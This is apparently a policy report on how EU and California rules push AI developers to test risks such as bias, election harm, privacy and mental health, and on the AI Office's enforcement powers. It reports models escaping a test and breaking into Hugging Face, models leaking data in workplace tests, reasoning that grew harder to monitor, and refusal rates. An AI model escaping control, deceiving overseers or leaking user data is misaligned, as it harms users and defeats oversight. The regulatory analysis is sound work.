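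These images are hard to fit into the Code because someone would have to show that the harm is specific to the most capable models. Lawmakers avoided that requirement by banning a type of app.

Even under a ban, a company that offers image editing has to test how often users can get past its filters. It would also need a much stricter standard than one based on the scores above, since a filter that stops 91% of attempts would let through 90,000 in every million.

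The Code names mental health and intimate images in the same sentence, so the responses can't have differed because of how it lists them. In both cases, action followed visible harm to people. OpenAI could reduce the mental-health problem by retraining its own model, and lawsuits gave it a reason to. No single company could have dealt with nudification, because people can make the images with many different tools.

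### Bias

Anthropic measures discrimination with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers published in 2021. Each question describes two people who differ in something such as age, race or disability. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old.

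Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both got 100% of the ambiguous questions right, so this half of the test is saturated. On the questions with enough information, Mythos 5.1 got 89.9% right, compared with 84.1% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also reports whether the errors lean towards stereotypes. A score of zero means no lean, and Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91% on the questions that gave enough information to answer. The negative score means the model was slightly too cautious, saying "cannot be determined" more often when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

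This is good evidence that the model doesn't guess from crude stereotypes when asked a short question, but poor evidence about the discrimination a court would care about. If an employer asks a model to rank 5,000 job applications, a slight preference for certain names or schools could affect hundreds of people without the model ever answering a question about a stereotype. A closer test would compare how the model ranks pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

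### Elections and political speech

For elections, Anthropic uses 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts based on patterns in real use. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to all but one of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. Anthropic added longer conversations in July 2026, starting with Claude Opus 5, and reported that this model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 handled 90% of the longer conversations properly through the API, and Fable 5.1 handled 88% properly in the company's app. The system prompt helped a lot with self-harm but made no clear difference here.

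The failures can be subtle. When a simulated user kept asking for a list of invented supporters for a campaign, Mythos 5.1 refused each time but described how someone could put one together. In another conversation, the user wanted a scene for a novel in which a caller misleads voters about where to vote. The model wrote the scene but left out the words of the call, which would have worked just as well on real voters.

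Anthropic's test of political even-handedness comes closest to covering freedom of expression. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the prompts in each pair ask for opposing views. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are equally good, whether each acknowledges other views, and whether the tested model refused. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

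Anthropic measures refusals of political requests across opposing views, but it has no threshold at which unequal answers or refusals would count as a serious restriction of speech. The grader could also share the tested model's slant, in which case the grading would miss it. A design based on pairs suits a debate with two sides better than an election with seven parties, and such elections are common in the EU.

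OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. This is relevant to free expression, but a model could refuse less often overall and still refuse one side's questions more than the other's.

### Privacy

A model can damage privacy by revealing personal information when someone asks for it, by helping one person spy on another, or by leaking its user's data. Developers have tests for all three, but report them in different chapters and under different names.

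OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to harmful requests include a category for personal data. OpenAI reports that the Thinking version's score in this category improved from 93.1% for GPT-5.1 to 96.6% for GPT-5.2, and that both Instant versions scored 100%.

Anthropic tests whether its models will help with spying by giving them 112 malicious tasks on a simulated computer. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused about 86% of them, and Opus 5 refused about 94%. Anthropic reports only the combined figure for each model, so the refusal rate for surveillance tasks could be higher or lower. In separate conversations about tracking and surveillance, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5.

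OpenAI treats leaks as an alignment issue in its card. It gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, with confusing permissions and ambiguous instructions. In the default setup for users, GPT-6 Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.5% of tests, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, so the rate in ordinary offices is probably lower.

A privacy regulator would have to collect these numbers from several chapters, and still couldn't use them to estimate the risk to privacy. A 4.5% leak rate on work tasks and a 96.6% score on personal data have no common unit. If either company treated privacy as a systemic risk, it would have to explain how it combines such results and what overall level of risk it would accept.

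### The environment, animals, jobs and power

Anthropic's card, which is more than 200 pages long, has no tests named for the remaining examples, but some of its results are relevant to them.

The Code doesn't define "non-human welfare". The drafters probably had animals in mind, and a tester could check, for example, whether a model helps people conceal cruelty on farms or ignores the animals when it gives advice on running a farm. A broad reading could also include AI models. Anthropic devotes 27 pages to the welfare of its model. It interviews the model about its circumstances, records signs of distress during training and asks which changes it would prefer. It found the model's view of its situation mildly positive.

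Economic security has a similar mismatch. The card reports how well the model does office, legal and other professional work, and Anthropic presents the gains as a reason to use the model. An economist could use the same scores as early evidence about which jobs the model might replace. But a benchmark can't show how many employers will replace staff or how quickly the displaced workers will find other jobs, so monitoring the labour market would be at least as useful as another test.

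The nearest evidence on concentration of power comes from Anthropic's tests of influence operations, which include requests to profile dissidents and activists. An authoritarian government might make such requests, and a model that refuses them denies that government one tool. The tests don't address a company that gains control of a market, or officials who use an obedient model to replace staff who would have objected to an illegal order.

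Risks to the environment may be the easiest of these to measure, because a company can meter the electricity and water that its data centres use. Those figures would not cover the environmental effects of what people do with the model, such as planning illegal logging or designing a better battery.

### Reporting harm within 15 days

The Code is stricter about these harms once they happen. Measure 9.3, in Zacherl's edition, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

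The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. A company would have ten days to report if a teenager died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot, and 15 days if the teenager survived with serious psychological harm.

Under the measure, this duty applies whether or not the company had listed the harm as a systemic risk. A signatory that decided before release that mental health was a matter for its product team would still have to report the case. It also has to look for such cases in sources like police reports, news stories and social media, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them.

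The first report describes the harm, who suffered it and the chain of events. A later report must also analyze the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, then has 60 days to file a final report.

The Code also directs companies to investigate incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". Risks in the open categories can therefore enter the assessment in a second way, because a company has to consider past incidents when it looks for risks. A company that had reported a dozen cases of serious psychological harm would find it hard to claim that the effects were too small to matter. It could still argue that weaker chatbots cause the same harm, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A root-cause analysis might help settle that question, for example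 by showing that the newer model's memory of earlier conversations had deepened a user's delusion.

Incident reports can't replace a threshold, because they come after somebody has been hurt. They also suit some of these harms much better than others. A death has a date and usually a family who will ask questions. The company must give the start and end dates of an incident, or its best estimate, and these are difficult to determine when a hiring tool has ranked women slightly too low for two years. The rejected applicants may never find out that a model was involved. Unless one of them complains or somebody audits the tool, the developer won't become aware of the harm, so the 15-day reporting period won't begin.

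## What have regulators asked for, and what does their guidance stress?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. It doesn't have to wait for companies to report harm. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

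### From questions to fines

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company for the documentation that the Act already requires, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what the lawyers write.

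If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, and may request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

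Article 92 refers to systemic risks in general, so the Office isn't limited to the four specified risks. For example, it could have experts compare how a model ranks job applications from men and women. The company might object that discrimination isn't a systemic risk from its model. If the company's documents didn't already show whether it had assessed its risks properly, the Office could reply that it needs the test to find out.

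The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Such a commitment could set a numerical limit for a broad risk category. For example, a company might promise a maximum difference between its model's refusal rates for opposing political views, and the Commission could hold it to that limit, though other companies could still choose their own limits.

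Under *Article 101*, a fine for an intentional or negligent breach can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the official text, the 3% cap also applies to ignoring a request for information, although Christoph gives a cap of 1% for that.

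An implementing regulation by the European Commission sets out the procedure for evaluations, expert appointments and fines. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's five-year time limit for fines but wanted stricter independence and competence criteria for the experts.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in late July, or about one person for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Office can't easily fix the shortage by hiring.

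### The August requests

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She said the Commission had asked some developers of "the most advanced" models about safety and security and, separately, more than 30 companies about copyright. It didn't send the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

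Mätzler gives a slightly different account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the AI Office sent providers a document called "Simple request for information" and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he is well placed to know what they received but isn't neutral.

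Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, including through physical security. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Some of these questions apply to every kind of risk. A company's answer about monitoring, for example, could cover users in mental distress as well as hackers. Virkkunen mentioned no question about which risks a company had left out of its assessment or what score would stop a release, though the Article 55 questions may go further than her summary. Neither the companies' answers nor the full list of recipients is public.

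In October, Virkkunen said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that people might later use powerful models to develop biological weapons, or that terrorists could obtain such models.

She also said that companies should not put a system on the market if they themselves call it very dangerous. Making this a rule could discourage honest ratings. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of its threshold when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber offence, then released the model with restrictions. If a Critical rating had meant losing the European market, the company would have had a strong reason to choose the lenient reading.

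According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Neither Euractiv nor Inside IT reports that the Office has tested a model or fined anyone.

### Models still in testing

The requests followed the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

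虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains why the EU AI Act's duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents could begin only at release. The Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

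There are good arguments against this reading. Lawmakers wanted companies to evaluate models before first releasing them, which would be odd if companies had no duties until release. Stan also reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale, the exclusion would be a poor defence.

The point at which the duties begin could also affect which test results regulators see. If the duties begin at release, a company that cancels a model might never have to show the AI Office why. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, and those results could be more useful to a regulator than the scores of a model that passed.

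### What the guidance covers

When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights" as examples of the large-scale harms that providers must address. The Commission singled out that one open category but didn't suggest how to measure it.

According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines for providers to place more trust in companies that sign the Code. Other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This difference in treatment affects how closely the Office examines a company, but it doesn't help the company decide what to test.

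Much of the later guidance concerns the people who do the testing. In July, the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. It summarised the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators must know the subject, know how to run evaluations, and be independent of the provider. Participants generally liked the proposal but suggested changes, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

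The system scores evaluators and sets no standard for the models they test, but it could still affect which risks get good tests. In its *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the European Commission asked for experience with systemic-risk evaluations, such as red-teaming, uplift studies and "white-box" tests, which examine a model's inner workings. A specialist in hiring discrimination or adolescent mental health may have done none of these. If the final criteria favour the same methods, companies could have trouble finding a highly rated evaluator for the open categories.

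The workshop didn't cover the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92, so an evaluator could be independent enough to work for a company under the Code but not for the Commission, or the reverse.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, on responsibility for systemic risk within a company. The company must assign four jobs: overseeing how it handles risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs.

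The abstract doesn't mention a specific risk or metric. The checklist could still help with the open categories, because a harm that builds up slowly is easy to neglect when no one is responsible for it. But the commitment applies only to systemic risks, so a company that has left discrimination off its list of systemic risks could fill all four roles without assigning anyone to it.

The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support its work on testing and evaluating models. The Commission describes him as internationally recognised for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. Verification means proving that a system stays within stated limits, so the limits must first be stated precisely. This is feasible for a rule such as "never send data outside this network", but much harder for "respect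 users' privacy". His background therefore seems more useful for evaluating loss of control than risks to fundamental rights, although the 60 members of the Scientific Panel can supply other expertise.

Three new reporting channels may do more to bring the open categories to the Office's attention. Anyone can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, including products such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. People who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Businesses that build on a model can report its provider through the third channel. For example, a recruitment company could report bias it noticed in a model's rankings, which the rejected applicants would probably never know about.

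### Assessors inside the companies

An "embedded" evaluator is an outsider who gets employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluators, planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see internal-only models and incident records, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It also asks when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods.

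The Office asks, among other things, which systemic risks embedded evaluators can assess best and which systems they would be unlikely to assess adequately. It hasn't suggested an answer. For mental health, evaluators with access to monitoring systems and incident records could learn things that pre-release tests cannot show. They would be less useful for hiring discrimination, because the employers who use the model hold much of the evidence.

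Two companies have already started. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

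The right to redact can matter a great deal, as it did in METR's October study of Anthropic, but METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing. In its call, the AI Office asks whether reports should indicate such redactions.

The choice of assessors also affects which risks get attention. METR is best known for measuring how long models can work alone, Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. These specialities are well suited to assessing loss of control. Neither announcement involves an organisation known mainly for work on discrimination, privacy or mental health.

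All this access is voluntary, so a company can refuse it. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Lena also reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Article 92 already lets the AI Office demand access to a model, but it doesn't mention placing staff inside a company.

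### What California can demand

California's SB 53 relies on companies to send information to the state. Large frontier developers must give the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue over violations. The statute doesn't give the state power to test a model, obtain its source code or order its withdrawal.

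California's SB 53, however, is clearer than the EU's law on internal use. Its quarterly summaries can cover a model that a company never sells. 虎嗅网 adds that SB 53 counts the computing power used to retrain a model, and that Illinois's law expressly covers development, although the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This summer's break-ins injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so most of them probably didn't qualify. Psychological harm to a chatbot's users wouldn't qualify either, although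 the EU's Code requires companies to report serious cases of it.

The public can't easily judge how actively California enforces the law. The state's public-records law doesn't cover the companies' incident reports or internal-use summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its yearly anonymised reports on incidents until 2027. The public would see a lawsuit by the attorney general but not a private exchange of letters.

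### Making companies declare their choices

Martino Lena argues that access alone won't give the AI Office what it needs, because companies still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Companies often present these decisions as technical when they are judgements about values or business. She proposes that the Office maintain a standard public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. The next revision of the Code would introduce this requirement without prescribing what companies should decide.

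One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as correct answers in its biology tests, which makes the company more likely to overestimate a model's ability than to miss a danger. She thinks the decision is defensible but that OpenAI should identify it as a choice in the model card. The card does include scores calculated both ways, so readers can see how much difference the choice makes.

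In her second example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better science can't fully settle whether that was acceptable. Her third example is Anthropic's decision about AISI's access. Outsiders can't tell whether safety, commercial interests or outside pressure mattered most in that decision.

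With a shared list, the Office could compare companies' decisions and ask why one differed from the rest. It could start with what companies have already published, as Martino Lena did for her examples. She considers fixed safety standards unrealistic because the technology changes quickly.

Companies could fill the list with boilerplate. If the Office doesn't say what a good justification looks like, "we judged the remaining risk acceptable" might be enough. Companies' lawyers might also make the entries vaguer, because a record of each judgement could help someone who later sued, claiming that the company had knowingly accepted a danger.

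People would also disagree about what belongs on the list. Choosing a safety margin of five percentage points depends partly on statistics and partly on how much risk someone will accept. A list short enough for 36 people to read the resulting material carefully would leave out many decisions. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, wouldn't have to take part.

The taxonomy wouldn't supply a metric for any open category. But if it included the decision to drop a risk, companies would have to explain why they dropped it, and the Code doesn't expressly require that now. A company that had dropped discrimination from its list of risks might answer that weaker models discriminate just as much, and the AI Office could then ask for supporting test results.

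## Why are some categories tested harder than others, and are the reasons sound?

The Code's drafters included discrimination on their main list of risks in December 2024 but had made it optional by March 2025. A company that drops discrimination from its own list is repeating that choice. The drafters gave two reasons for the change, and developers have since offered others.

### How the list shrank

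The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Version | Main list of risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Main list |
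| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, manipulation, illegal discrimination | Main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Optional list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | One of many examples to consider |

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs moved automated AI research into the entry on human oversight and kept discrimination as a separate risk. This risk covered discrimination in high-stakes automated decisions and in products that inherit a model's bias. For each identified risk, including discrimination, signatories would have had to say what level was unacceptable.

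In March 2025, the chairs said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the risks they removed serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also let companies add risks, to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set", so they seem to have seen the remaining four risks as a starting point.

Civil society groups had wanted the Code to give more weight to harms to rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, thought the first draft already neglected well-evidenced harms of this kind in favour of theoretical safety risks (CDT (2024)). CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft downgraded them to "optional". 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that, as a result,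 outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified. That is still a problem under the final Code.

The large developers' safety frameworks show their preferences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dates the first of these frameworks to late 2023, a year before the Code's first draft. It reports an emerging consensus among its members on CBRN, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour. These risks overlap with the Code's list, perhaps because the drafters chose risks the companies would accept, or because both groups relied on the same research.

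Critics won some concessions in the final version. Signatories must draw on the longer list when they look for risks, and the drafters added public mental health, economic security and concentration of power to that list.

### Severity

The Frontier Model Forum thinks safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum considers harm severe if it seriously hurts many people or causes economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

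The best reasons for testing weapons risks first are that the harm could be severe and irreversible. If a company underestimates how much its model helps someone make a pathogen, retraining the model won't remove the pathogen. Retraining can fix a chatbot's bad dieting advice within weeks, although some users may already have been harmed.

But the argument doesn't explain the split between the Code's two lists very well. Harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list even though Google DeepMind expects it to cause damage fairly slowly, while major accidents, which could kill hundreds of people within hours, are in the open categories.

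A severe harm can also be very unlikely. Suppose one model creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a chatbot contributes to 30 suicides a year. The expected toll from the attack is 10 deaths a year, so the chatbot does more expected harm. However, nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely. If the true chance were 100 times higher, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. This uncertainty makes it reasonable to spend more on the risk with the worst outcome.

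A company can spend more on testing one risk and still set limits for the others. Under the recitals of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies should assess and reduce each systemic risk in proportion to its size, which allows lighter tests for smaller risks. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for mental-health tests, so setting a minimum score would add little to the cost, although it might occasionally delay a release.

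### Speculative risks and harms with evidence

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, responded to the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024), arguing that the drafters had their priorities wrong. It called loss of control "speculative" and CBRN risks remote, and pointed out that automated AI research isn't in itself a harm. It was more worried about companies putting immature systems into important roles on a huge scale. Its examples include AI-written code that causes an outage like CrowdStrike's, and models that help decide who gets unemployment benefits.

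Hugging Face thought work on the speculative risks would leave too few resources for the harms with better evidence. It also thought small developers would suffer most. Large companies can pay for their own tests, but small developers rely on shared, open research, which is hard to organise around a risk that nobody has clearly defined. Hugging Face has an interest here, since many small developers use its platform. It repeated its objection to the list when it commented on the third draft.

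The complaint about speculation has been weaker since 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was well short of a catastrophe, but it showed that models can act outside their developers' control. Hugging Face had been less dismissive of cyberattacks, and its proposed list included hackers using AI to find and exploit flaws automatically. The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret, because models now outscore most experts on written laboratory questions but nobody knows how much that would help an attacker.

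The other half of the complaint looks stronger than it did in 2024. None of the first draft's six categories covered mental health, and families have since sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they link to chatbots.

It's less clear that work on one group of risks takes resources from work on the other. Biosecurity experts and clinicians are different people, and Anthropic's model cards report both weapons tests and conversations about self-harm. Competition for resources is probably more serious at small companies and at the AI Office, where 36 people have to cover everything.

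### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

The chairs' legal reason for removing discrimination was that a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. But that definition was already law when they included discrimination in the second draft, so they must have changed their reading of it or decided to apply it more strictly.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls the stricter reading a second hurdle, because a model already has to be among the most capable for these duties to apply, and each risk then has to come from those same capabilities. CDT argues that this defeats the purpose of the Act. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents that breach fundamental rights, and it lets the European Commission write its own rules if technical standards don't protect those rights well enough. CDT finds it odd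 that lawmakers would let a Code neglect those rights.

This is a good argument about what lawmakers wanted, but the second requirement comes from the words "specific to" in the Act's definition, not from the drafters. CDT also argues that a model's enormous reach should count, but reach is a separate condition in the definition.

In its other argument, CDT accepts the strict reading and tries to show that bias satisfies it. It cites research on African American English, a dialect that descendants of enslaved people speak in the United States. The research found that larger models could process the dialect better and still show more bias against it. If bias grows with a model's size, it may be specific to advanced models.

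That evidence covers one kind of bias in one country, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Claude Mythos 5.1 made fewer errors than its predecessor on the questions in Anthropic's bias test that give enough information to answer. Developers could run the same discrimination tests on models of different sizes and publish the trend.

A strict reading would also make it harder to justify assessing harmful manipulation, since Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more persuasive than the model before it in Google's experiments. Companies must assess manipulation anyway because the Code requires it. For discrimination, similarly weak evidence can keep a risk out of the assessment altogether.

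### Marginal risk

Developers also ask how much a new model adds to what people can already do. The legal definition compares advanced models with weaker ones, while the Forum's definition compares them with any existing tool, including a search engine. A model's refusal to give a recipe for a poison does little to protect people if the recipe is already in every library.

Companies compare their models against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft used the tools currently available, including models that anyone can download. Meta counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. The same model could therefore look dangerous against Anthropic's baseline but not against Meta's.

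A moving baseline also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up even though none crosses a limit. If each new model made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one, ten releases would multiply the chance of success by about 2.6 (1.1^10).

For social harms, the comparison can miss what is new. Suppose a person applies for ten jobs, and each employer has a 50% chance of rejecting them, independently of the others. The chance that all ten say no is

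0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten employers use the same model, which gives the same verdict every time. The chance of ten rejections is then 50%. The model is no harsher than the employers were, so comparing single decisions would show no added risk. The added harm comes from many employers relying on one model. The chairs raised a similar concern in December 2024, when they worried about discriminatory patterns passing into many products.

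The marginal-risk argument is therefore persuasive for dangerous information but much weaker for decisions a model makes about people. A company that applies the argument to discrimination risks should compare whole labour markets rather than single decisions.

### Other laws

The chairs' second reason was that other laws already cover the risks they had removed. They named the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, and two laws for large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Specialised regulators know more about their fields than the AI Office does, and companies shouldn't have to write the same assessment twice.

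CDT goes through these laws one by one and finds gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for systems mostly bind the company that builds a product, such as a recruitment tool. That company must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the tool may not remove it.
- Regulators decide case by case whether the General Data Protection Regulation applies to a model at all.
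- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers" and contains no duties specific to fundamental rights.

CDT adds that the third draft gave product makers little information about a model's training data, so they would have had to find and fix bias without knowing where it came from. CDT is an advocacy group and picks cases that support its argument. Even with little information about the training data, a recruitment company can test how its own tool ranks candidates, probably more realistically than the model's developer can.

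The same argument would also justify skipping tests for hacking and biological weapons, since criminal law already forbids both, and nobody accepts it there. Those laws mainly punish the attacker, so somebody still has to check the model. Another law is a good reason for the AI Office to hold back only if it puts a duty on someone who can test the model and get it changed. By CDT's account, none of the four laws reliably does so for a developer that only supplies a model.

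### Context

Whether a model harms someone often depends on where people use it. A bias that does little damage in a chat about films could keep people from getting jobs if the model is part of a recruitment tool. Developers can't know every product that will include their model, so they have some reason to leave tests for such harms to the companies that build the products.

But the risks from weapons and cyberattacks depend on context too. A model's help with a virus matters only if somebody has a laboratory, and its skill at hacking matters more when hospitals don't update their software. Developers deal with this by choosing a specific scenario to test. Hugging Face argued that, because of context, nobody could usefully evaluate large-scale manipulation at the level of the model. Developers must now assess that risk, and Google DeepMind has since run such an evaluation with more than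 10,000 volunteers.

The drafters didn't excuse signatories from considering context either. In the final recitals, they ask signatories to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software around a model and the computing power it will have in use. Job applications and benefit claims are foreseeable uses. Anthropic already does something similar when it tests conversations about self-harm with and without its app's system prompt.

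The argument is strongest for effects on whole societies. A developer can test how its model ranks 5,000 job applications, but not how wages change when half of all employers use it.

### Measurability

Cohere and Anthropic have each left a risk out of a framework because they considered the research too immature. If nobody can measure a harm, a threshold for it would be arbitrary, and a company could easily manipulate the result.

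The drafting record doesn't support this explanation for discrimination. When the chairs chose the risks for the second draft, they considered whether developers could assess each one and whether existing work had shown that at least partial assessment was possible, and they included discrimination. In the March 2025 draft, they deleted these practical considerations, saying that such considerations could change and might depend on the company. They also removed discrimination from that draft, but for the two other reasons.

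Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured which of the Code's concerns public benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the Code from those that five large developers mention in their public documents. They added a newer set of expert questions, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model then labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested, out of the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies on the drafters' list. A question could have several labels.

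The table sets some of their counts beside the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published.

| Capability or tendency | Benchmark questions | Does any of the three have a threshold or tier for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up (hallucination) | 104,640 | No |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | No |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | Yes |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 | Yes |
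| CBRN abilities | 17 | Yes |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | Yes |
| Carrying out AI research | 0 | Yes |

The companies set thresholds for risks that these benchmarks barely covered, but not for risks with plenty of benchmark questions. A lack of ready-made tests therefore didn't stop them from testing for a risk they considered important enough, because they hired experts and built new tests.

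### How far to trust the counts

Prandi and colleagues checked the labelling model against human experts on 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

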